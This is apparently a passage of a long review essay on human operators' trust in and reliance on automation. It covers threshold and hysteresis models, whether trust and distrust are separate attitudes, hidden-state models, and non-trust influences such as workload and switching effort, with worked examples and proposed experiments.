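| 2 | Faulty | −0.6 | −0.375 | Manual |
| 3 | Repaired | +0.3 | −0.04 | Manual |
| 4 | Repaired | +0.3 | 0.13 | Manual |
| 5 | Repaired | +0.3 | 0.22 | Manual |
| 6 | Repaired | +0.3 | 0.26 | Manual |
| 7 | Repaired | +0.3 | 0.28 | Automatic |

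The operator takes two steps to leave the automation and five to return, even though the model gives failures and successes equal weight. The inertia rate is the same in both directions, and the two thresholds are equally far from zero. The return is slow because the repaired automation is only slightly better than manual control, so *P* approaches 0.30 and has to get most of the way there to pass 0.27. If the repaired automation were better by 0.6, *P* would go to 0.11 and then 0.36, and the operator would return in two steps. If it were better by only 0.25, *P* would never reach 0.27, and the operator would stay in manual control permanently despite knowing that the automation was better.

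Real people may also give failures more weight, as Yang and colleagues found in their memory task. Victor Riley, whose experiments on automation use Raeth and Reising drew on, suggested a different reason why operators are slow to return to automation. If a pilot can do the job by hand and the automation mainly saves work, a failure matters more than a recovery, so the pilot will switch the automation off quickly and back on slowly. We can't tell from a slow return alone which of these explanations is right.

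### Inertia and hysteresis

Inertia and hysteresis delay switching in different ways. Inertia slows changes in *P*. Without it (*s* = 1), *P* in the example would jump to −0.6 at the first faulty step and to +0.3 at the first repaired one, and the operator would switch immediately both times. Hysteresis comes from the gap between the two thresholds. Without that gap (*θ* = 0), the operator would stop relying on the system at step 1 and resume at step 4, still a little late because of inertia.

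Because of this gap, the operator uses the automation at step 1, when *P* is −0.15, but works manually at step 6, even though their preference for the automation is higher, at 0.26. An experimenter looking for a single threshold might conclude that preference had no influence on behaviour, although it controlled both switches. Testing this account therefore requires knowing which form of control the operator was already using.

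Gao and Lee say that *θ* should be higher when a decision is important, complex or risky, because people deliberate for longer. Higher risk can therefore make an operator keep relying on the automation for longer, whereas in the first account it makes them take over sooner. With *θ* at 0.5, the operator in the example would switch to manual control at step 4 of a continuing fault instead of step 2. They would then stay in manual control after the repair, because *P* approaches 0.30 and can't pass 0.5. An experiment could distinguish between the two accounts by raising the stakes just before a fault and timing the takeover.

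### When the operator can't see the automation

The example assumed that the operator could see the repair while working manually. That is reasonable for some systems. Gao and Lee give the example of radar in air traffic control, whose performance controllers can watch even when they don't accept its information. But people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it, and the same is usually true of an automatic pump controller.

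Suppose that the operator switches to manual at step 2 and can no longer see how the automation would perform. They last believed its capability was 0. If they keep that belief, the difference they perceive stays at −0.6 even after the controller is repaired, because they can't see the repair's effect. *P* goes from −0.375 to −0.49, −0.54 and −0.57, and settles at −0.6. It never rises above 0.27, so the operator never returns to the automation.

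In the actual model, the operator can return to the automation, because their belief about it drifts back towards its starting value when they aren't observing it. If the operator began with an accurate belief of 0.9 and *b*₀ is 50, they return after about 170 steps. If *b*₀ is 1, the belief goes back to 0.9 immediately and they return after five steps. They return whether or not anyone has repaired the automation, so a person who forgets this quickly would keep going back to a broken controller. An operator who began with a belief of 0.8 would never return, because the perceived advantage of 0.2 is below *θ*.

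Noise could also push *P* over the threshold, and outside the model an operator might try the automation again out of curiosity or because of an instruction. The example shows only that distrust can outlast its cause because the operator has stopped collecting evidence, even if the operator isn't stubborn or resentful.

Gao and Lee compared the two kinds of automation in a simulation. Reliance was the same for both until the fault ended. After that, simulated operators who could observe the automation went back to it more readily than those who couldn't. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference could explain why trust failed to recover fully in the pump experiment, while participants in some other studies went back to repaired automation without delay. The explanation is plausible, but those studies differed in other ways too, and the simulation involved no people.

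The same problem can affect self-confidence, because someone who leaves the automation on all day learns nothing new about their own manual skill. In the experiment that Gao and Lee used to test their model, self-confidence rose considerably when people worked manually during automation faults. Taking over can therefore make operators less likely to return to the automation, both because they stop getting evidence about it and because they get practice working without it.

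### How well the model fits

For that test, Gao and Lee used data from See's 2002 experiment on whether sound helps people run a simulated juice plant. In the laboratory, 24 participants tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning or recycling it. Half heard sound linked to the state of the plant, and half heard unrelated noise. The first day had six trials without faults. The second and third days each had six more trials without faults, then ten in which the faults grew. The faults affected automatic control on one of those days and manual control on the other.

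Gao and Lee tested whether the model reproduced how people divided their time over 28 of the 38 four-minute trials. They ran 100 simulated operators through the same faults, and the model accounted for 74, 77, 77 and 79 percent of the variance in the four conditions. Participants mostly spent either all or none of a trial in automatic control, and the gap between the thresholds allowed the simulated operators to do the same.

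Some of this success comes from choosing parameters to suit the data. The model has six parameters, five of them free. Gao and Lee set the values partly by rules from the original theory and partly by searching for a good fit, then reported how well the model fit the same experiment. They acknowledge that a good fit isn't a sufficient test and call for data from a wider range of tasks.

They also changed one parameter at a time in the condition with sound and manual faults first, where the chosen values explained 79 percent of the variance:

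| Change to the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| No gap between thresholds (*θ* = 0) | 6% |
| Much wider gap (*θ* = 0.7) | 4% |
| No inertia in trust or self-confidence (*s* = 1) | 77% |
| Beliefs that catch up in one step (*b*₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Beliefs that barely respond (*b*₁ = 100) | 35% |

The gap has a large effect, while inertia in the attitudes adds only two percentage points. Even with *s* at 1, some delay remains because beliefs still take time to adjust. Gao and Lee don't report a run that removes both delays. Still, these results support hysteresis in switching much more strongly than they support any particular rate of inertia in trust.

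They also don't prove that a gap between thresholds caused the pattern. People may have decided at the start of each trial how they would run it, then stuck to that plan for four minutes. That would also produce trials spent entirely in one form of control, even if there were no threshold on trust.

Gao and Lee calculate *θ* as 1.9 times the spread of the noise in *P*. That gives 0.27 if the noise in each attitude has a standard deviation of 0.1, but they describe 0.1 as the variance, which would give 0.85. *θ* is also a setting on the model's own scale, so a value of 0.27 doesn't mean that people switch when their trust and self-confidence ratings differ by 27 points out of 100.

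The simulated attitudes followed the average ratings fairly well. Correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for trust and from 0.82 to 0.86 for self-confidence, except in one condition where the self-confidence correlation was only 0.47. Much of that mismatch came from one participant, whose self-confidence collapsed when the fault began. Each condition had only about six people, so one unusual person could change the average a good deal.

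The test also left out the case in which operators never return to automatic control. Every trial began in that mode, so participants saw the automation working or failing before they could reject it, and Gao and Lee treated it as observable throughout. People might behave quite differently in a plant where nothing switches the controller back on every four minutes.

### Smooth averages and sharp switches

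Earlier plant experiments found that use of automation rises along an S-shaped curve as trust overtakes self-confidence. Gao and Lee fitted a curve of this type, called a logit curve, to the behaviour of their simulated operators:

percentage using automatic control = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−5.13 × (*x* + 0.09)))

Here *x* is trust minus self-confidence. The shape value of 5.13 sets how steeply the curve rises. The bias of −0.09 puts its midpoint slightly below zero, so operators whose trust and self-confidence are equal use automatic control 61 percent of the time. The curve gives 25 percent automatic use at a difference of −0.3 and 88 percent at +0.3.

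The curve explained 97 percent of the variance in simulated data. This shows that the model can produce the kind of curve found in experiments, but not that the values 5.13 and −0.09 describe real operators.

A gradual curve like this doesn't rule out thresholds, since every simulated operator followed a sharp switching rule. The average is smooth partly because operators with the same *P* can have different histories. When *P* is near zero, some have come down from high trust and are still in automatic control, while others have come up from low trust and are still working manually. Noise smooths the curve further. Among real people, differences in individual thresholds would smooth it more, as could have happened in Yu and colleagues' quality-inspection task.

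If ten operators have trust equal to their self-confidence, their average use of the automation is 60 percent whether six use it for a whole trial and four don't use it at all, or all ten use it for 60 percent of the trial. Only the first pattern is what a threshold model predicts. The individual records from See's experiment look much more like the first pattern, which an average alone would have hidden.

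Averaging over trials causes a similar problem when people switch at different times. If a different person takes over on each of trials 21 to 30, the group's use of automation declines steadily for ten trials, even though each person switched abruptly. Researchers can avoid this by aligning the records by when each person switched instead of by trial number. They can then check whether trust minus self-confidence was lower just before people left the automation than just before they returned to it, as the model requires.

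### Hysteresis in trust itself

In Gao and Lee's model, hysteresis affects the choice of control. Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, propose that trust itself has hysteresis. They borrow the idea from magnetism, where iron keeps some of its magnetisation after the magnetic field weakens. In their proposal, trust corresponds to the magnetisation, and the operator's experience of whether the system meets expectations corresponds to the field.

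Trust moves in a loop between calibrated trust at the upper end and distrust at the lower end, where the operator rejects the system. One disappointment may not lower trust, but several can add up. Trust falls more steeply than it rises, so bad experiences lower it more than good ones restore it. Operators also never return to the neutral state they were in before first using the system, because experience has changed what they expect of it.

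Unrein and colleagues add that the longer trust has stayed at one end of the loop, the harder it is to move. Gao and Lee's model has no such effect. In the worked example, an operator whose *P* has been 0.30 for two hundred steps reacts to a fault exactly as one whose *P* has been 0.30 for two steps. An experiment that gave one group a short period of good system performance and another group a long one before the same fault would show which account is more accurate, provided that both groups reported equal trust when the fault began.

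The proposal's definition of expectations has a gap. Unrein and colleagues say that an expectation is met when events match what the operator anticipated, and that met expectations build or restore trust. But an operator who distrusts a system expects it to fail, so by this definition a failure should restore trust. Unrein and colleagues presumably mean that the system has to perform well, in which case the model needs a standard of good performance that doesn't fall along with trust.

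Their paper reports no data testing the proposal. It also gives no equations, so it doesn't predict how many failures would move a particular operator from one end of the loop to the other. The paper assumes that operators have to keep working with the system after they come to distrust it, which gives trust a chance to recover. An operator who can switch the system off and leave it off may never have the experiences needed to regain trust.

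## Third account: trust and distrust are separate states

The first two accounts put an operator's attitude towards a system on one scale, with distrust at the bottom. The third account treats distrust as a separate state, but researchers mean two different things by this. Some, mostly those who study trust between people, argue that trust and distrust are two dimensions, so someone can have a lot of both. Others keep a single dimension of trust but model it as having only two levels, high and low, with sudden jumps between them. Evidence for either claim isn't evidence for the other.

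### Trusting and distrusting at the same time

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, proposed that people can trust and distrust the same party simultaneously. They described distrust as a confident expectation of bad conduct, which is more than the absence of a good one. Their framework was for human relationships, but for an aviator with an automatic tracker the four combinations might look like this:

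| Trust | Distrust | What the aviator does |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Leaves the tracker on and rarely checks it |
| High | High | Leaves it on, but checks it often and keeps a hand on the joystick |
| Low | Low | Works by hand, but would try the tracker if asked |
| Low | High | Switches it off and makes sure it stays off |

On Marsh's scale from −1 to +1, an aviator with no opinion scores zero, but no score represents an aviator with both high trust and high distrust.

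The best argument for two dimensions is that distrust seems to have its own causes and consequences. *Distrust* (2023), a critical review of the research, gives the example of two parties who are competent and completely honest with each other, but still come to distrust each other because each finds the other's principles unacceptable. Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017), in *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust*, list other causes, including broken contracts, scarce resources and surveillance at work. The consequences they list include constant monitoring and revenge, but also the benefit that distrustful people more readily notice unusual possibilities.

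Distrust can also sustain itself. According to *Distrust*, distrustful people avoid the other party, so they learn little about it, and they tend to interpret even friendly signals as deception. Gao and Lee's model allows for the lack of learning, but its operator gradually comes to trust a repaired controller after watching it run well. A distrustful operator might instead suspect that the good performance conceals a fault.

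A list of causes doesn't prove that distrust is separate from trust, though, unless some of them change one without changing the other. A broken contract presumably lowers trust as well as raising distrust, which is what we would expect if the two were on a single scale.

It's also unclear how much of this applies to machines. Some researchers divide the beliefs behind distrust into incompetence, malevolence and deceit. An operator can easily think a pump controller is incompetent, but is unlikely to suspect it of deceit. Conflicting values seem more relevant. The virtual house in Halvachi and colleagues' simulation was working as designed when it turned lights off to save energy. Making it do this more reliably wouldn't have helped someone who wanted the light on.

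### Distrusting one function or the whole system

A pilot might leave tracking to the automation while guarding against its mistakes in communications. This is possible only if distrust can stay within one function. Some researchers hold that real distrust always spreads to the whole relationship, so nobody could trust and distrust the same party at once. *Distrust* concludes instead that distrust spreads in some cases but not in others. If it does spread, a failure in communications should make the pilot take back tracking too.

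A simulator study gives some evidence that low trust in one drone partly spreads to others. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants supervised four drones with automatic target recognition. Participants could check an image themselves before deciding whether the software was right. In one condition, the software on one drone was 70 percent accurate and the other three were perfect. Participants who received information about accuracy trusted the faulty drone much less than the others. But they also trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more often, than informed participants whose four drones were all perfect.

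A single dimension of trust could account for all of this. An aviator could have a trust of 80 in the tracking and 30 in the communications, and a bad experience with one could slightly lower trust in the other.

A mixed attitude towards one function is harder to explain with a single scale. Suppose the aviator leaves the tracker on but keeps a hand on the joystick, because the tracker once locked on to the wrong vehicle. A single scale can still account for this if a trust of 60 is enough to use the tracker but not enough to stop checking it. The two explanations differ in what would end the checking. On a single scale, a long run of successes should be enough. With two dimensions, successes might raise trust while the fear of another wrong lock remains. A safeguard that prevents the tracker from choosing certain vehicles might remove that fear without improving the aviator's opinion of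 its tracking.

### The questionnaire that treated them as opposites

The Jian checklist has seven items about trust and five about distrust, and its developers concluded that the two were opposites. According to *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024), the developers collected words that people associate with trust and distrust, then asked participants to rate how closely each word was related to one or the other. The trust and distrust ratings correlated at −.95 to −.96, close to a perfect negative correlation.

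However, those correlations are about words. People would probably also rate "sugary" as close to "sweet" and far from "bitter", yet dark chocolate can be both sweet and bitter. The ratings show that "trust" and "distrust" have opposite meanings, but not whether someone can have both attitudes towards one machine. To find that out, researchers need to ask people about actual systems.

### Factor analyses of the answers

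Factor analysis estimates how many underlying attitudes could have produced the correlations between questionnaire items. If trust and distrust are opposites, one factor should be enough once the distrust answers are reversed. In 2008, Spain and colleagues tested this with 60 students who did a monitoring task with an automated aid, and found that two correlated factors fitted the answers better than one.

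Wright and colleagues repeated the analysis with 503 completed checklists from 91 people in six US Army simulator studies, in which participants worked with an autonomous agent to find targets. They also found two factors, one for the trust items and one for the distrust items. With the distrust items reverse-scored, the factors had a correlation of .56, or .69 when each person contributed only one checklist. People who scored high on trust therefore usually scored low on distrust, but there were many exceptions.

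*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests, an online experiment with 1,485 participants. Each participant watched two videos, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot. The AI behaved well in one video and badly in the other. A model that treated trust and distrust as two factors fitted the answers clearly better than a one-factor model. A common measure of misfit, which should be below .06, fell from .157 with one factor to .103 with two. The two-factor model still didn't fit well on that measure, although it passed on two others.

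Trust and distrust moved in opposite directions in the experiment. On the seven-point scale, average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it made absurd mistakes, while average distrust was 2.31 and 4.81. We would expect the same pattern if trust and distrust were opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues put more weight on emotions as evidence that the two are separate. Positive feelings had a moderate correlation with trust but only a weak negative one with distrust, and these correlations should be equal in size if trust and distrust are perfect opposites. Participants only watched videos, so the experiment can't show whether distrust changes what people do.

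### How wording can create a second factor

All the trust items on the checklist are favourable to the system and all the distrust items are unfavourable. The checklist alone therefore can't show whether people answer the two sets differently because they have two attitudes or because they react differently to the two kinds of wording. Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, and others don't notice when the items switch between favourable and unfavourable.

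A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each person has just one attitude, *A*, where higher is more favourable, and an unrelated tendency to agree, *Y*. Ignoring random error, their answers are:

favourable items = *A* + *Y*

unfavourable items = −*A* + *Y*, which becomes *A* − *Y* after reversal

If *A* has a variance of 1 and *Y* has a variance of *v*, the correlation between the two sets is

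*r* = (1 − *v*) ÷ (1 + *v*)

If respondents have no tendency to agree, *v* is 0 and the correlation is 1. If *v* is 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 0.60, and a factor analysis will produce two factors even though each person has only one attitude. A correlation of 0.60 is similar to the correlations of .56 and .69 in the Army data.

This doesn't prove that wording caused the second factor there. Wright and colleagues removed checklists that looked careless, which should have reduced the problem. But their rule also removed any checklist on which at least three distrust answers matched at least four trust answers, because they regarded such answers as contradictory. Someone who gave a 6 to most items of both kinds might have been careless, or might have had both high trust and high distrust, as Lewicki and colleagues thought possible. Deleting these checklists makes such people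 harder to find.

A better questionnaire would word some trust items negatively ("I am not confident in the system") and some distrust items so that agreement means less distrust ("I don't need to be wary of the system"). If the answers then group by wording, the second factor is an artefact, but if they group by whether the items ask about trust or distrust, the case for two attitudes is much stronger.

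Wright and colleagues also tried to show that separate scores are more informative, using one study in which 20 people worked with an agent under four conditions. The effect of condition differed between trust and distrust scores. But they hadn't reversed the distrust scores for this analysis, so a single attitude that rose and fell would produce the same result. Trust fell from 5.16 in the third condition to 4.50 in the fourth, while distrust rose from 2.14 to 2.55. Perceived reliability also correlated significantly with trust in all four conditions but with distrust in only one. This evidence is more promising, but with 20 people, a significant correlation and a non-significant one may not really differ.

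I think the factor analyses are a good reason to report the two scores separately, since adding them loses information. They are weaker evidence that operators have two separate attitudes.

### High trust, low trust and sudden jumps

A hidden-state model assumes that a person is always in one of a few states, which the researcher infers from behaviour. Suppose operators rely on a system 90 percent of the time when their trust is high and 10 percent when it is low, and each failure gives an operator with high trust a 30 percent chance of dropping to low trust. If everyone in a group starts with high trust, average reliance will be 66 percent after one failure, 49 percent after two and 37 percent after three. As with thresholds, the group average falls gradually even though each operator who loses trust does so in a single step.

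Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, fitted a model of this kind to data from the 340 participants in the second account. The participants, recruited online, used a mouse to steer a cartoon penguin past six obstacles. Before each of ten trials, they chose whether to switch on an "automation assistant". The assistant only multiplied their mouse movements by a number between 0.7 and 1.5, so it could help people who oversteered and hinder people who didn't. The number changed after the fifth trial. After every trial, participants rated their trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100.

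The model has four hidden states, combining high or low trust with high or low self-confidence. Its two observations are whether the participant switched the assistant on and whether they reported high or low self-confidence. The chance of moving between states depends on whether collisions went up, down or stayed the same, whether the trial was faster or slower, and which of three ranges the assistant's multiplier was in. These factors make 18 combinations, and the model has 152 parameters.

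In the model, 81 percent of participants start with high trust and 61 percent start with low self-confidence. The next table gives the chance of relying on the assistant in each state, and the chance of high trust on the next trial when the multiplier was in the middle range (1.0 to 1.2). "Better" means fewer collisions and a faster time, and "worse" means the opposite.

| Current state | Relies on assistant | High trust next, if better | High trust next, if worse |
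|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust, low self-confidence | 51% | 2% | Over 99% |
| Low trust, high self-confidence | 10% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| High trust, low self-confidence | 50% | 22% | Under 1% |
| High trust, high self-confidence | 89% | 94% | 94% |

These reliance rates contradict the second account. If people compare trust with self-confidence, those with high trust and low self-confidence should rely on the assistant most, but their modeled reliance rate is 50 percent. Those with high levels of both should be undecided, but their modeled rate is 89 percent.

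Confident participants rarely lose trust unless the assistant is damping their mouse movements and they hit more obstacles. Their chance of dropping to low trust is then 44 percent if they were faster and 68 percent if they were slower. Once their trust is low, their chance of returning to high trust is at most 15 percent per trial, perhaps partly because people who switched the assistant off learned nothing new about it. Williams and colleagues write that worse performance with a middle or high multiplier very probably destroys high trust regardless of self-confidence, but in their tables, confident participants have a 94 or 97 percent chance of keeping it.

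The pattern for unconfident participants is much stranger. Someone with low trust who does worse is almost certain to switch to high trust, and if they do worse again, they are almost certain to switch back. Williams and colleagues suggest that people with low trust and low self-confidence blame themselves for a bad trial. That could explain the rise in trust, but it's hard to see why the same people would blame the assistant one trial later.

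I suspect the labels are the problem. Among unconfident participants, reliance is almost the same in both trust states, so a choice to rely on the assistant is almost no evidence of which state someone is in. If both trust states are equally likely beforehand and a confident participant switches the assistant on, the chance that they have high trust rises to 0.89 ÷ (0.89 + 0.10), or about 90 percent. For an unconfident participant, it is 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.51), or about 50 percent. Yet reliance was high whenever participants rated their own trust as high. The hidden state called "high trust, low self-confidence" may therefore not be what people mean when they report high trust and low self-confidence.

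### Were the two levels discovered or assumed?

Williams and colleagues assumed two levels each for trust and self-confidence because earlier models had done so, and they report no comparison with three levels or a continuous scale. They acknowledge that a continuous version could represent small changes better. To compare the model with people's ratings, they counted every rating above the median as high and every rating below it as low, which produces two groups from any set of numbers.

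The model's measure of trust is also nearly circular. The researchers did not fit it to the trust ratings, and they used the known link between trust and reliance to decide which hidden state to call high trust. Even the ratings are not fully independent of behaviour, since participants saw a definition of trust that began with "assured reliance".

The model predicted reliance better than the difference between trust and self-confidence ratings did, scoring 0.72 against 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this compared a model with 152 fitted parameters and a memory of earlier trials to a simple subtraction, without the other ingredients of the second account's models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the score which feature of their model improved the predictions.

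De Visser and colleagues define trust as a continuing process of setting and updating a "discrete interaction policy" towards another agent in risky situations. An operator's policy might be to accept every target identification, to check each one, or to ignore the software and search by hand. This is a useful way to describe behaviour, because people probably do adopt rules instead of deciding afresh each time. But policies change in steps by definition, so an abrupt switch can't be evidence that the attitude behind it is discrete. An operator's confidence in the software could fall gradually while their policy stays the same.

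### Observations that would separate the possibilities

The view that trust and distrust are separate would gain support if one event changed only distrust and another changed only trust, with both measured for the same function and with balanced wording. For example, an experimenter could tell some operators that a tracker secretly reports their mistakes to management, and tell others that the tracker works less well in fog. If the reporting raised distrust without lowering trust, and the fog lowered trust without raising distrust, a single scale couldn't easily explain the results. Distrust should also predict checking and other precautions among operators with equal trust.

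To show that trust has two levels, researchers would need frequent ratings from the same person. The ratings should cluster around a high and a low value, with few in between, and the person should move from one cluster to the other in a single step. Small differences within a cluster shouldn't affect reliance. A model with two levels of trust should also predict new data better than a model with a continuous scale. An abrupt takeover isn't enough evidence, because an operator whose trust changes gradually could also take over abruptly when it falls below a threshold.

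A run of identical failures would provide another test. In the simple two-level model, if someone's trust is still high after two failures, it has the same 30 percent chance of dropping at the third as it had at the first. If trust instead declines continuously towards a threshold, a takeover becomes more likely with each failure. Researchers would have to allow for differences between people, because those who lose trust easily will take over early and leave a more tolerant group behind.

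One continuous scale would be the best explanation if ratings regularly took intermediate values, larger failures produced larger drops, and distrust rose whenever trust fell once the rating items had balanced wording. The possibilities can also combine, since trust and distrust could be two dimensions that each change gradually or each have two levels.

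## Fourth account: behaviour changes for reasons other than trust

The first three accounts attribute a switch to the operator's attitude towards the system. The fourth holds that many switches happen while that attitude stays the same, as when an aviator hands tracking over to the system because the radio has become busy.

### How well trust predicts reliance

The average correlation between trust and use is only .15, so other causes could explain much of the variation in use. Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability, and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. This difference alone doesn't rule out a threshold, because someone whose trust rises from 40 to 60 won't change their behaviour if their threshold is 30 or 70.

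Trust seems to predict checking a little better. Patton averaged the correlations between trust and how much people looked at the automation and got −.31, so more trusting people tended to check less, with trust accounting for about 10 percent of the variation. But the average comes from only three correlations, two from one study of 35 people and the third from six people. Adding a study in which participants had to click to see more information shrinks the average to −.14.

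The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a simulated process plant. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) report a high positive correlation between trust and use. Operators used the automation they trusted and rejected the automation they distrusted. The .71 in Patton's collection comes from this laboratory work and is based on only six people.

Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) take a middle position in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. They say trust and reliance generally correlate positively, but the strength of the relationship varies widely. They also list workload, risk, the environment and the automation's performance as major influences on use. A weak correlation between trust and reliance can't show which of these factors affects use, or whether any does so without changing trust, so each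 has to be examined separately.

### Workload

An operator with too many jobs has to neglect one or hand one over, so a heavier workload should increase reliance even on a system the operator doesn't much trust. Patton cites four studies in which people depended more on automation as their tasks got harder, and two that suggest the opposite. In much of this research, the automation was always present and people decided only whether to follow its advice. Workload has had much less effect on whether people switch automation on or off.

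In Patton's first experiment, about 150 undergraduates in a laboratory dispatched trucks as the trucks filled with packages, while matching barcodes on the other half of the screen. They could switch on an alert that told them when to dispatch, which was correct for 13 trucks out of 15. Harder barcodes cut matching accuracy from 93 to 81 percent and truck dispatching from 63 to 57 percent. Yet 60 percent of people chose the alert in the easy condition and 55 percent in the hard one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust hardly differed either, at 5.49 and 5.35 out of 10.

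This result counts against workload as a cause, although the manipulation may have been too weak. Participants rated their workload at 3.33 out of 5 with easy barcodes and 3.55 with hard ones, and they were about equally confident in their own dispatching in both conditions.

Another result from the experiment fits the fourth account better. Some participants practised without the alert first and then with it, while others practised in the opposite order. Those who started without the alert chose it more often afterwards, even though the gap between self-confidence and trust was nearly identical in the two groups (1.00 and 1.03 points). Patton suggests that working by hand first made the benefit of the alert more obvious. The difference in choices was only just significant (*p* = .04), and participants gave their ratings after choosing, so the result needs repeating.

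Patton's second experiment made the automated task itself harder. Fifty online participants looked for one hostile ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20, and could switch on an aid that highlighted suspects. They used it 67 percent of the time, with no reliable difference across the four levels except when Patton compared only the easiest with the hardest. That difference is hard to interpret because the aid also got worse as ships were added. It highlighted the hostile ship in 89 percent of trials with five ships and 62 percent with twenty. Participants rated their trust only at the end, so the ratings can't show whether trust differed between levels.

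In the third experiment, Patton changed how hard the task seemed without changing how hard it was. Perceived workload influenced use, but so did changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence. Workload may act partly through the comparison in the second account, since people who feel overloaded may expect to do worse by hand.

Workload has a clearer effect on checking. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang (2017) in which a heavier task load changed neither trust nor reliance, but people spent less time looking at the automated task. In another, by Karpinsky and colleagues (2018), people looked at the automated task less as workload increased, even though they trusted the automation less. If trust alone controlled checking, they should have looked more. An operator may therefore stop checking because they have no attention to spare, even if they don't trust the system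 more.

### The effort of switching

Taking over takes effort because the operator has to find the control, work out what the system was doing and pick up the task partway through. This should make people stay in whichever mode they are already in, automatic or manual.

Suppose manual control would earn an operator 2 points a minute more than the automation, but taking over uses up time and attention worth 10 points. Taking over is worthwhile only if more than five minutes of the task remain. An operator with ten minutes left should switch, while one with four minutes left should keep using the automation, even though both have the same low opinion of it.

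The effort of switching could also explain the gap between thresholds in Gao and Lee's model, since people would stay in one mode for a whole trial if switching took a lot of effort. If effort is the reason, making the switch easier should narrow the gap, and people should switch less towards the end of a trial. If the gap comes from deliberation about trust, there is no reason to expect it to depend on the time remaining.

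Patton cites a study by Harris and colleagues (1995) that gave participants seven hours of training before letting them choose among levels of automation. Trained people changed levels more often than newcomers, in part because switching took them less mental effort. This fits the effort explanation, but seven hours of practice also teaches people about the automation and their own skill. A more convincing test would give equally trained people either a single button or a slow menu for switching levels.

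### Fatigue, rules and keeping a skill

Patton cites Hoff and Bashir's (2015) proposal that three other factors can affect reliance without changing trust: physical well-being, time pressure and the available alternatives. All three are plausible, but the case for them rests more on reasoning than on experiments that varied them while measuring trust. Fatigue, for example, might increase reliance because a tired operator hands over a job to save effort, or leaves the automation on because taking over is too much trouble.

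Rules can lead operators either to rely on a system or to stop using it, regardless of trust. If a procedure requires pilots to disconnect the autopilot at a certain height, even a pilot who trusts it completely will do so. Switches caused by a rule should be easy to recognise because everyone makes them at the same point, whereas we would expect pilots who disconnect because they have lost trust to do so at different times.

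Operators who want to keep a skill rely less on automation, and this effect may be strongest when the automation is working well. A pilot who wants to practise landing by hand will choose a clear day and a quiet airport. In a log, that looks like rejecting an autopilot that works. An experiment could offer some operators credit for manual practice and test whether they took over more often than others who trusted the system equally.

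### Handing control to a vehicle and back

Interviews can identify causes that a log of takeovers would not record. *The Role of Rejection within the Trust Calibration Process*, by Nguyen, Fidock and Ditchburn, describes an Australian defence study of 11 people in a military vehicle simulator. Participants looked for supply drops on a fictional island while supervising a robotic vehicle. When it veered off course or stopped, they could drive it themselves (teleoperation) and later return to supervision. Participants didn't know that the "robot" was an investigator at a separate station, trained to drive as a robot would.

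The vehicle encountered 12 difficult situations, including blocked roads and rough ground, in trials of about 40 minutes. The researchers then interviewed each person for about half an hour on how they had decided to switch.

Participants mainly took over in response to the vehicle's speed and the severity of the obstruction. A branch on the road called for a different response from an unfinished road. They used other cues to decide when to give control back, waiting for a straight road and considering which of their earlier requests the robot had refused. The robot could refuse if, for example, the driver had not completely passed the obstacle. One participant described learning by "trial and error from the rejections" to keep driving until the road straightened.

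Most refusals came between five and twenty minutes into the trial. People who received many early refusals stayed in manual control for longer and were still guessing late in the trial what the robot could handle. By the end, refusals had stopped and no longer affected their decisions. Most participants wanted the display to explain each refusal.

Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as trust calibration, in which repeated refusals lower trust in the robot for that kind of obstacle. But the participant who waited for a straight road may only have learned when the robot would accept control. An operator can trust the robot completely and still wait until it will accept control. During a refused handover, the operator is also driving by hand only because the robot rejected the request. If a log recorded only the mode, those minutes would be mistaken for the operator's refusal to rely on the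 robot.

With 11 participants, the study can show that such cues exist and that operators can describe them, but not how common they are or whether speed would still prompt takeovers if the obstruction stayed the same. Participants' later explanations may also leave out influences they didn't notice. The biggest limitation for the fourth account is that participants completed the trust questionnaire only after training and at the end, so nobody knows whether their trust stayed level when they took over. An unfinished road might well have lowered it briefly.

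### Risk and trust in a continuous model

Perceived risk can make a driver take over even if the automation has done nothing wrong. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance during Automated Driving*, include it alongside trust and workload. All three change smoothly, and each follows an equation of the same form. For risk it is:

risk next second = *a* × risk now + *b* × road + *c*

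The road term is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The number *a* represents inertia, *b* is the effect of the construction zone and *c* allows for drift over time. Each driver has their own values of *a*, *b* and *c*.

Reliance, in contrast, is all or nothing. The automation is on if at least one of these conditions holds, and off otherwise:

- trust is above the driver's trust threshold
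- perceived risk is below the risk threshold
- workload is above the workload threshold

Suppose a driver's trust stays at 0.6 throughout, below their threshold of 0.7, and their workload stays too low to matter. They use the automation only because perceived risk, at 0.3, is below its threshold of 0.4. Suppose also that *a* is 0.9 and *b* and *c* are both 0.03. When the car enters a construction zone, perceived risk starts rising towards 0.6. It reaches 0.403 after four seconds, and the driver takes over. If the zone is long enough for perceived risk to settle at 0.6, the driver switches the automation back on 11 seconds after leaving it.

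Because of the word "or" in the rule, this driver would leave the automation on if their trust were 0.8, however dangerous the road seemed. In Marsh's formula, higher risk always raises the trust required, but under this rule it has no effect on anyone whose trust is above the threshold.

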